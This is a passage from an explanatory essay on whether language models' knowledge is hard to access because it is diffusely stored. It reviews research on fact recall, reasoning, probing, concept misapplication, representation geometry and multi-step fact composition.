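Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, a probe at the person's name predicted their employer with about 2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed near that level until just before the employer appeared in the text, then jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question that gave only the name did not supply enough of this pattern. When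 the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe at the name could read all six attributes.

This comes closest, of all the evidence on facts, to supporting the access claim. The model couldn't use knowledge spread over a whole passage until it attached that knowledge to one cue. But the knowledge was spread over the words needed to trigger it, which is different from being spread over the weights. Luo and colleagues also argue that a concept scatters because it appears in many different samples, whereas here the fact scattered when it appeared in a single wording, and varying the wording brought it together.

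Varied text about some people also helped the model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, while everyone else still had only one. Accuracy on questions about the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues offer a likely explanation in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They followed a small model as it learned similar biographies. For a long period, it made no progress on individual people while it learned to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. Once it did this, its errors led to changes in how it processed the name, and it began to learn facts about individuals. The delay was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Frequent examples can therefore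 build a method of recall that also works for rare ones.

A model trained on several wordings of a fact can still fail to recall it in some kinds of question. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained existing models on ten wordings each of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. Llama 3 8B then answered every simple question correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions. The models had mostly learned which words go together, so they were almost as likely to name Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not".

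Zhang and his co-authors also trained models on indirect text. A passage might assign a color to each of several cities and then give the color of Andoria's capital. To predict that color, a model has to work out which city is the capital. After this training, Llama 3 8B got 98.8% of the multiple-choice questions right, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from 52.5% to 97.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 42.5% to 100%. Text that requires a model to use a fact evidently makes the fact more usable than text that merely states it. This fits the earlier explanation that models are good at grammar because predicting text constantly requires it.

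### How thinking helps

A model that can recall a fact may still fail to use it in the next step. In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4 gave 99% of celebrities' birthdays correctly, but when asked to answer yes or no to whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, it was right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. It could answer such questions if it wrote out the person's details first. A small model that could recall every birth month in their synthetic data had the same weakness. They saw similar failures in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in October 2024, though these models are now old.

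Writing down a birthday helps the model with the next step, but it is less obvious why thinking should help with a one-step question, such as when someone joined a hall of fame. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with thinking on or off. They gave each model up to 100 attempts at a question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate for every model, nearly doubling it in some cases. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps was probably not the main reason thinking helped.

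One reason is that generating text gives a model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from switching the model into thinking mode. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping or made the answers worse.

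The content of the thinking matters too. Gemini answered incorrectly without thinking when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. To test whether the list itself had helped, Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. The model again named the right king, but it did not when given meaningless text of similar length. Across both question sets, short lists of facts like these gave most of the benefit of thinking when the model had many attempts.

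The method can make answers worse, because a model may recall related facts wrongly. On one set of questions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference arises because models make more mistakes on hard questions, in both their thinking and their final answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared attempts at the same question.

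Models also don't automatically think in the way that best helps them remember. Ma and Hewitt (2026) report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, and that further training could improve it more.

These experiments make it more plausible that describing a concept in the prompt helped models on CoreCognition by cueing their recall, since related information can help a model recall an answer that isn't in the prompt. They also make it more surprising that thinking helped so little with CoreCognition's basic concepts, although that comparison used earlier, weaker reasoning models.

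### Does repetition bury knowledge?

If knowledge were hard to retrieve simply because it appeared in many examples, models should have the most trouble recalling the facts they encounter most often.

Models recall rare facts less easily than popular ones, even when they have stored both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text, but popular facts probably appear more often and in more varied contexts.

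Calderon and colleagues conclude that the problem with rare facts is mainly recall, because popularity affects recall much more than encoding. But the strict test for knowledge could produce much of that contrast. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, and the results are independent. The two kinds of fact will then differ by one point on encoding but by 22 points on knowledge. Either way, popular facts are easier to recall, so repetition alone does not make recall harder.

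The best defense of the dispersal hypothesis is that popular facts are linked to names, unlike regularities such as object permanence. Nearly every text about Barack Obama contains his name, so each one strengthens the connection between the name and the facts. Texts that illustrate object permanence share no such word, so repetition might not make the concept easier to retrieve.

This answer is reasonable, but it attributes the failure to the lack of a cue rather than to diffuse storage. The synthetic celebrities also suggest that a model can learn an unnamed pattern. Their biographies taught the model to connect a person's attributes with the person's name, although no sentence stated this pattern. The model then applied it to people whose own biographies were not varied enough to teach it. Learning the pattern directly helped the model predict the celebrities' biographies, whereas keeping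 track of a hidden ball may seldom help a model predict ordinary text.

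## Do models use the abstract principles they encode?

A stored fact can answer a question by itself, but a principle helps only if the model applies it to the case at hand. For example, a model might correctly state that a stove heats only what is on it, and a probe might be able to read from the model's activations whether a pot of soup is on the stove. The model might still not use this information when it predicts what will happen to the soup.

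### Why a successful probe does not show use

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and language models questions such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___", with the options "warmer" and "colder". They count "colder" as correct because the soup is not on the stove.

Suppose a model answers this question using two numbers in its activations. The number h₁ is 1 if the soup is on the stove and −1 if it is on the table. The number h₂ is 1 if someone has turned on a stove and 0 otherwise. The model answers "warmer" if ah₁ + bh₂ is above zero and "colder" if it is below. Here are three models with different values of a and b:

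| Model | a | b | Soup on the stove | Soup on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores where the soup is | 0 | 2 | 2 (warmer) | 2 (warmer) |
| Gives it some weight | 1 | 2 | 3 (warmer) | 1 (warmer) |
| Gives it most weight | 2 | 1 | 3 (warmer) | −1 (colder) |

A probe can read the soup's location perfectly in all three models, but only the last one gets both questions right. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that if several descriptions of a situation can be read from a network's activations, a probe can't show which one the network is using.

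To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by running the model on the table question and replacing only h₁ with its value from the stove question. The score then changes by 2a, which is 0, 2 or 4 in these three models, so the size of the change measures how much the model relies on the soup's location. As in causal tracing, a small effect is ambiguous because another part of the network may compensate for the change.

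### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. This test requires no access to the models' activations. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then seemed to recognize that they did not rhyme.

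The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked them to identify examples of each concept, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing. The published failure rate for identifying examples is 55%, which is double the actual share of wrong answers.

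Doubling is the right correction for guessing on two-option questions, although *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that it inflates the numbers. However, the 55% can't be compared with the two figures of 40%, because only the 55% is corrected for guessing.

The post's other, more serious objection is that people also misapply concepts they can define, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. In reply to the worry that their tasks are too hard, they give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. This is plausible for the rhymes, but less so for the psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum for people wondering whether they are overreacting. Without human scores on the same questions, it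 is unclear how much of the gap between defining and applying concepts is peculiar to models.

Some of the models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. These rates are half the published scores, which the paper doubles. All the models are now old, and the low rates for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, suggest that this inconsistency may have been easier to fix than the name "Potemkin" implies.

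The choice of concepts matters most for the dispersal hypothesis because Pareto optimality and the Shakespearean sonnet are distinctive. Each has a name, a standard definition and a limited set of texts about it, and the question supplied the name. The models retrieved the definitions but still misapplied the concepts, so a model can fail to apply a concept that wasn't scattered across its training data.

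Models' knowledge of definitions is also less reliable than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but judged definitions unreliably and rejected some correct ones.

### Knowing what someone believes

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a larger gap in reasoning about other people, which is part of core knowledge. One benchmark, SimpleToM, pairs each short story with a question about a character's state of mind and another about what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the state-of-mind questions but only 28.9% of the behavior questions.

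Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. Llama scored 28.9%, so something in the stories was leading it to the wrong answer. When Saxena and colleagues reminded it of the character's state of mind, its score rose to 63.2%. Extra training on a related question and its answer, just before the test, raised this to 69.7%.

The reminder's effect is good evidence that Llama was not using information it could produce on request. This resembles the access claim and the way thinking helps models recall stored facts. But 63.2% is only 13 points above guessing, so much of the improvement came from removing a bias toward the wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement with help does not prove the model had already encoded everything it needed. They tested only three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the gap was small or reversed on some of their other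 benchmarks.

### Basic concepts in pairs of sentences

A broader test of everyday principles in text is EWoK, which Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built around minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one detail. A typical item has two contexts and two outcomes:

- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. (Outcome: the piano is right of Ali.)
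- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. (Outcome: the piano is left of Ali.)

For each outcome sentence, the model earns half a point if it gives the sentence a higher probability after the matching context than after the other one, so guessing scores 50% on average. A model can't do well just by favoring sentences that are common in its training data, because each outcome is right in only one of the two contexts.

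Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 items in 11 domains. The best model scored 80% and people scored 95%. These are the scores in seven of the domains, in percent:

| Domain | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Material dynamics (such as pouring and folding) | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
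| Quantities | 72.5 | 82.3 | 98.6 |
| Physical dynamics (such as rolling and sliding) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Agents' properties (such as preferences) | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Physical relations | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Spatial relations | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

All of these domains involve everyday regularities, yet the average model scored 24 points higher on social interactions than on spatial relations. Ivanova and colleagues had expected social knowledge to be easier because writers leave out what they can plainly see. This reporting bias explains the difference by what the text contains, without any assumption about how the network stores it.

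When Ivanova and colleagues controlled for domain, models were slightly more accurate on items with more common words. Without this control, models did worse on those items, because the two hardest domains, physical and spatial relations, happen to use very common words. The uncontrolled result therefore only appears to favor the dispersal hypothesis.

Larger models did only slightly better. Llama 3 scored 77.5% with 70 billion parameters and 74.6% with 8 billion. Falcon's score rose 6 points from 7 billion to 40 billion parameters, and MPT's rose about 2 points from 7 billion to 30 billion. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

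Details that should be irrelevant also affected the results. Changing the names and objects in the items moved the scores of two models by as much as 7 points. A crude method that only compares the words in the context with those in the outcome did badly overall, but the items it did better on tended to be easier for the models too, though not for people.

The way the researchers asked also made a large difference. When they had models rate each combination from 1 to 5 and counted ties as wrong, Llama 3 70B fell to 59%. MPT 7B, which had scored 73% when judged by its probabilities, fell to 2%, because models like it often gave every item the same rating. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar gap for grammar. It compares how often models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences with how often they judge grammar correctly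 when asked. In the languages with the most training data, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 47 percentage points higher when judged by its probabilities than when asked, and the largest scored 7 points higher.

In these cases, the models use a regularity that they cannot report, which is the reverse of Potemkin understanding. This fits the general idea that a network can contain knowledge that a question fails to elicit. But the gap shrank in larger Gemma models, and Luo and colleagues' premise about large networks implies that it should widen.

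### Soup, stew and coffee

People made mistakes on EWoK too. Many accepted that if a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is then south of Chao. Studdiford and Lupyan built their study around errors like this. They wrote everyday scenarios modeled on EWoK, gave them to 142 people and 46 models, and compared which questions were hard for each.

People chose the right option 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, but its pattern of errors was the closest to people's. When Studdiford and Lupyan grouped the questions by topic and form, Gemma's results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The strongest models were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often make.

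Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and often failed when it was on the table. But people were very good at choosing "table" to fill the blank in "The soup is on the ___. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder", so they must have had the principle and been able to use it when the question drew attention to where the soup was.

The kind of food mattered even more. When the table held coffee, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it held stew. Inattention doesn't explain such errors well, since a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, and wrote justifications for them.

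However, some of these answers may not be mistakes. A reader might assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew and will move it there next. The stew will also get colder only if it started warm, which isn't stated. Coffee in a cup is usually hot, and people are unlikely to put the cup on a stove. The difference between stew and coffee could come from sensible guesses about details missing from the story. This objection is weaker for the compass questions, because turning around never changes the answer. Even there, people did better with a distant city (64%) than with a nearby object such as a painting (58%).

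### Heads that track content and heads that track structure

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models responsible for these patterns. They call these parts neurons, but they are attention heads. The procedure, applied to each scenario, was as follows:

1. They wrote three variants that change the relation being tested and therefore the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south".
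2. They wrote three more variants that change only irrelevant content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.
3. For each head, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the head's activations came from one of the variants and everything else stayed the same.

The models had both abstraction-sensitive heads, which had more effect when the relation changed, and content-sensitive heads, which had more effect when the content changed. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, and their activations better predicted which questions people would get right.

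The researchers also switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The combined results for 15 models were similar. The researchers conclude that pattern matching produces the models' human-like answers, even though the models also encode the abstract structure.

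This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can encode a principle without relying on it much, but the choice of outcome made this result more likely. Human accuracy varies with content, as it does for stew and coffee. A head that ignored content completely could not help a model reproduce that variation, even if it helped the model find the right answer. Accuracy is a fairer test of abstraction-sensitive heads. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' preference for right answers more than removing abstraction-sensitive ones did, but the statistical evidence for this difference was much weaker.

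The method for classifying heads is also limited because it estimates only a head's direct effect on the output and misses effects that pass through later layers. The researchers report, however, that these estimates agreed closely with the effects of actually removing heads. They did not examine the feed-forward layers, which might do some of the abstract processing. Removing a few abstraction-sensitive heads did little harm, but the objection that diffuse storage is hard to damage applies here too.

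GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 got nearly everything right, so intervening on their activations would be the most informative. Studdiford and Lupyan could not do this because they used both models only through an online service. They doubt that these models' representations are more abstract, but their experiments can't settle the question.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Researchers can fully control the principle in an artificial world. Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems governed by Newton's laws. Like object permanence in ordinary text, the law of gravity held in every example but was never stated. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

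To test whether the model had learned the law, they trained it further on a few examples of a related quantity and studied how it generalized. A model that already represents masses and distances should easily learn the force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the same procedure was given the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

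The odd formulas may mean little, since a search program will find some formula even for predictions that are mostly noise. But the poor predictions are enough to show that the model did not generalize in a Newtonian way. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar failure in models trained on the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, these models often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which was the information they needed to predict the next move.

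Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked it to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. These models can easily state Newton's law, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models may not have connected them to the law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see.

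With 100 past positions, a probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it was the other way around, and R² for the force was about 0.999. The reason is clear from the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (force/mass) × Δt².

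A model given only two positions needs the force to predict well, but with a long stretch of the orbit, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting the curve gave more accurate predictions.

Their probes show that the two-position model encodes the force, but not that it would use the force in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Their simulations were also simpler, with a central body whose mass never changed. Even so, the comparison is hard to explain with the dispersal hypothesis. Gravity was present in every example for both models, and no example emphasized it, yet how easy the force was to read depended on whether the model had another good way to make its predictions.

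### A weak principle or a strong cue?

A model that simply couldn't access a principle would have to guess, and it would be right about half the time on two-option questions. Llama scored well below that on behavior (28.9%), as did many people on the questions about soup and stew. Scores this low suggest that a competing cue favored the wrong answer, as the familiar look of a receding bridge may have done for GPT-4o in Concept Hacking.

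Competition and the dispersal hypothesis can both be true, because other cues will more often outweigh a principle that is hard to retrieve. In the example with h₁ and h₂, the model that gives the soup's location some weight fails because a is smaller than b, and diffuse storage could be why a is small. Removing the competing cue is one way to separate the two explanations. If Ali turns on a radio instead of the stove, h₂ is zero, and this model correctly answers "colder". A model that gets the radio version right and the stove version wrong can retrieve the principle but doesn't give it enough weight. A model that gets both wrong either lacks the principle or can't retrieve it.

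The human results make competition the more natural explanation for such errors. People who say that stew on a table will get warmer still know that a stove heats what is on it. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that these people can recognize their mistake on reflection.

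## How does the geometry of representations affect combining knowledge?

To apply a principle, a model has to combine it with other knowledge, such as the fact that the soup is on the table. Luo and colleagues suppose that models fail to do this with basic concepts because the concepts' patterns are spread over too much of the network for later steps to use. But how easily a network can combine two pieces of knowledge may depend more on how their patterns are arranged relative to each other than on how widely each one is spread. Researchers call this arrangement the geometry of a representation.

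### Turning active sentences into passive ones

The phrase "buried too deeply" comes from a dispute about how networks represent sentences. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a system can process the structure of such sentences only if its representation of each sentence contains separate representations of the parts. They thought a network that blended the parts into one distributed pattern might encode the structure but could not use it.

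Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, answers them with an experiment that he had first published in 1990. It used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each kind. The experiment had two stages:

1. One network, the encoder, learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them.
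2. Another network received the 13 numbers for an active sentence and learned to produce the 13 numbers for its passive version. It never extracted the individual words.

Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the 50 remaining active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded into the correct passive sentence. Training from passive to active worked equally well. If the network had only memorized the pairs, it should have done no better than chance on new sentences.

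Two things made a perfect score easier to achieve. First, the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. When it trained on only a sample of them, it generalized to a limited extent. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a later paper, attributes the limited generalization to the way Chalmers coded the words and reports perfect generalization with a different code. Second, the test required only new combinations of words in familiar positions. With 75 of the 125 sentences in training, every name had almost certainly appeared both as subject and as object.

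The patterns may also have been less spread out than Chalmers thought. Imre Balogh later silenced the encoder's units one at a time and found that a mostly separate group of units held the contents of each position in the sentence. The second network could therefore make a sentence passive largely by moving the contents of one group to another. Chalmers's experiment still shows that a network can transform a compressed sentence in one step, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge spread over every unit.

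### Spread and overlap

Suppose each feature, such as "the ball is under the left cup", is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers across its units. The layer adds together the patterns of all active features. To read one feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds up the results.

If a feature of strength 1 is spread evenly over a layer with d = 4,096 units, it changes each unit's value by only 1/64 or −1/64. The next layer recovers the feature at full strength by multiplying each of these values by a weight of the same size and sign and adding the results, which gives 4,096 × (1/64 × 1/64) = 1.

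The other active features interfere with this reading. If their directions are random, each one adds or subtracts about 1/√d. These contributions partly cancel, so k other features produce a typical error of about

√(k/d).

With 100 other features active, the typical error is 10/64, or about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. Concentrating the feature we want to read in a single unit would not make it any easier to read. If the other 100 features remained spread out, each would add or subtract 1/64 at that unit, and the typical error would again be 10/64.

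Overlap between features matters far more than random interference. Suppose the dot product of another feature's direction with the one we want is 0.6 rather than near zero. Whenever that feature is active, it adds 0.6 to the reading, almost four times the typical error from the 100 random features combined. The next layer can avoid this by reading along a direction at right angles to the other feature, but the signal then falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

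Superposition is possible because a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The extra features cause little error as long as few are active at once. With 1,000 others active, the typical error in reading a feature rises to 0.49, which makes the reading unreliable.

Looking for many features at once is also more error-prone than looking for one. If 100 features are active and the network counts any reading above 0.5 as a sign of an active feature, an inactive one will pass this threshold about once in 1,500 readings. That is rare for a single feature, but a network checking 100,000 features would get about 70 false alarms. Such crowding could make it hard to combine knowledge, but it would affect facts as much as basic concepts.

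### New combinations of familiar parts

Directions can also help a network deal with combinations it has never encountered. Suppose it represents a scene by adding one pattern for the object and another for the place:

h = (pattern for the object) + (pattern for the place).

During training, the network meets a ball behind a sofa, a ball in a box and a cat behind a sofa, but never a cat in a box. It can still represent the missing scene, because

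cat in box = cat behind sofa + ball in box − ball behind sofa.

If the patterns for objects are at right angles to the patterns for places, a weighted sum that detects "in the box" for balls will also detect it for cats. If they overlap, replacing the ball with a cat changes the sum even when the place stays the same. If the network has an unrelated pattern for each pairing of object and place, what it learned from the other three scenes won't help with the fourth.

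*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) links generalization to this kind of separation, known as factorization. In one experiment, networks estimated two hidden quantities from a series of observations. After a single observation, the networks represented the quantities separately. A network with all its connections trained kept them separate to the end. In a network with only the connections into and out of its core trained, the two representations became entangled, and the network could no longer distinguish the quantities. The paper suggests that this happened because the untrained core mixes information over time, not because of the number of units holding it.

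### A table of links or a map

Facts in the weights have a geometry too. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways in which a network can store links between items. In an associative memory, each item u has an arbitrary pattern Φ(u), nearly at right angles to the others, and a matrix W holds the links:

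score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all linked pairs.

This works like a table. The score is high if training linked the two items and close to zero otherwise. The feed-forward memories for Paris and Tokyo in the earlier example are of this type. In a geometric memory, the links instead determine the patterns themselves:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Geometric representations work more like a map than a table. Suppose a model learns that A is next to B, B is next to C, and C is next to D. A table of these facts has no entry relating A to C. But a standard method for placing linked items on a line, based on a matrix called the graph Laplacian, puts A, B, C and D at 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. A is then 0.38 from B, 0.92 from C and 1.30 from D, so the positions show that C is farther from A than B is, but closer than D, even though no training example mentioned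 A and C together.

To get scores from the formula, give every item a second coordinate of 0.5, so that A is (0.5, 0.65) and B is (0.5, 0.27). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives the last column:

| Pair | Steps apart | Score from the table | Score from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | −0.17 |

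The map's scores fall as the number of steps increases, but they are less precise than the table's. B and C are neighbors, just like A and B, but B and C score less than half as high as A and B. Their score is not far above that of A and C, which are not neighbors. A little noise could make the model miss a real link or produce a false one.

### Finding a path in one step

Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave real networks a puzzle that is very hard to solve with a table, to see which kind of memory the networks use. The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central item. A transformer memorized every link in the graph, in both directions. It also learned the complete route from the center to the end of some paths. It then had to produce the route for a path whose end it had never been asked about.

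The first step is the hardest, because the model must choose the right path among all those that start at the center. If it stored the links in a table, it would have to trace them back from the end, one at a time, before producing any output. The longest paths needed about ten lookups. If training rewards only the final answer, the model gets no credit for partly correct lookups, and the time to find the whole sequence should grow exponentially with its length.

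The transformer nevertheless learned to do it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on the links and, for 75% of the paths, on just the first step of the route. The models then chose the first step on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 items. Mamba, a different type of network, also succeeded. Models trained in the usual way fail at such puzzles even on tiny graphs when the links are in the prompt rather than memorized.

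The patterns the models had learned for the items explain this. The pattern for the end of a path was closer to the pattern for the first item on the same path than to those for first items on other paths. The models could therefore solve the task by finding the nearest item instead of doing many lookups. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the patterns at their random starting values, the model could not build a map and failed at the task. On small graphs, models with frozen patterns could still memorize the links.

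This is a problem for the dispersal hypothesis. In an associative memory, each fact makes its own contribution to the matrix, which is fairly close to being stored separately. In a map, each item's position depends on links throughout the graph, so the knowledge is more thoroughly mixed, and this mixing lets the model combine it. Training also brought together information about distant items that was scattered across the training examples and not stated in any of them. Maps formed even in models trained only on single links, without any routes.

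Researchers only partly understand why this happens. On tiny graphs, a table can form after two training steps, while a map takes about 100. The networks had room for a table, and maps appeared even without the usual techniques that discourage memorization. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network and traced the map to the way training tends to favor broad patterns over local ones. Saxe and colleagues' theory of how networks learn about animals and plants describes a similar tendency.

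Maps have drawbacks besides imprecise recall. Because facts share the same positions, changing or deleting one can disturb others, and two items that lie close together may appear to be linked when they are not. The evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from artificial symbols, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results in ordinary language as mixed. They also had to include every link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse in their large graphs, and natural text rarely states links both ways.

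### Questions that need two facts

The simplest test of combining facts in ordinary language is a question such as "What language do people speak in the city where John Doe lives?" If John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model has to retrieve Tokyo and then use it to retrieve Japanese. A model that thinks before answering can write "Tokyo" and then process that word through all its layers to retrieve Japanese. A model that answers immediately has to complete both lookups in a single pass through its layers.

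The order of the layers can make it impossible to combine two facts. Suppose a model with 32 layers works out that John Doe lives in Tokyo by layer 16, but stores the language of Tokyo only in layers 2 to 6, where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport. Those layers have already run by the time "Tokyo" is available. The second fact is intact in the weights, and the model can give it when asked directly, but can't use it to answer which language is spoken where John Doe lives. That would be a true failure of access, caused by which layers store the fact and not by how widely it is spread.

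Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, looked for such effects in OLMo 7B. They invented 20 people and paired them with 20 real cities, each of which also had a language and a landmark. Their two experiments put the new fact in different positions:

| | New fact learned in training | Test question | Position of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
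| Experiment 1 | The city where a person lives | The language spoken in that person's city | First step |
| Experiment 2 | The person associated with a city | The person associated with the city that has a given landmark | Second step |

In both experiments, the model ranked the right answers to the test questions higher among the possible answers as it learned the new facts, although it never trained on those questions. This measure is more lenient than accuracy, because an answer can move up the ranking without reaching the top.

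Feng and his co-authors then looked for the parts of the network that had stored the new facts. For each feed-forward layer and attention head, they estimated how the model's score for the right answer, R, would change if that part alone received its new weights and all the others kept their old ones:

contribution = R(new weights in this part only) − R(old weights everywhere).

Training had stored the facts at two sites, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. The early site let the model use a new fact as the first step in answering a question, and the late site let it use one as the second step. This fits the explanation about the order of layers. It also means that storing a fact in more of the network can make it more useful, because the model can still reach a late copy after completing the first step. The backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found in deeper layers might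 serve the same purpose, though nobody has shown this.

Parts of the network outside the storage site have to turn the question into a cue for the stored fact and then convert the result into an answer. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns these operations when it reads about the consequences of facts it already knows. If so, the order of the training data should matter, and they found that a model taught a new type of consequence failed to generalize when all the facts came after their consequences. This result gives some support to Luo and colleagues' rival explanation, that models lack basic concepts because they learn everything in a jumble, although the facts tested here were about people and cities rather than basic concepts.

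How well a model handles two steps also depends on what the second step is. Feng and colleagues note that models generalize reliably to some consequences of a fact and not at all to others. OLMo could go from a person to a city to a language, while the much larger GPT-4 could not go directly from a celebrity to a birthday to whether the month was even-numbered. Perhaps this is because people often write about the languages of cities but almost never about whether a birth month is even. A model would then have had much more practice using a city as an intermediate step than using a month.

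### Two halves of a skull

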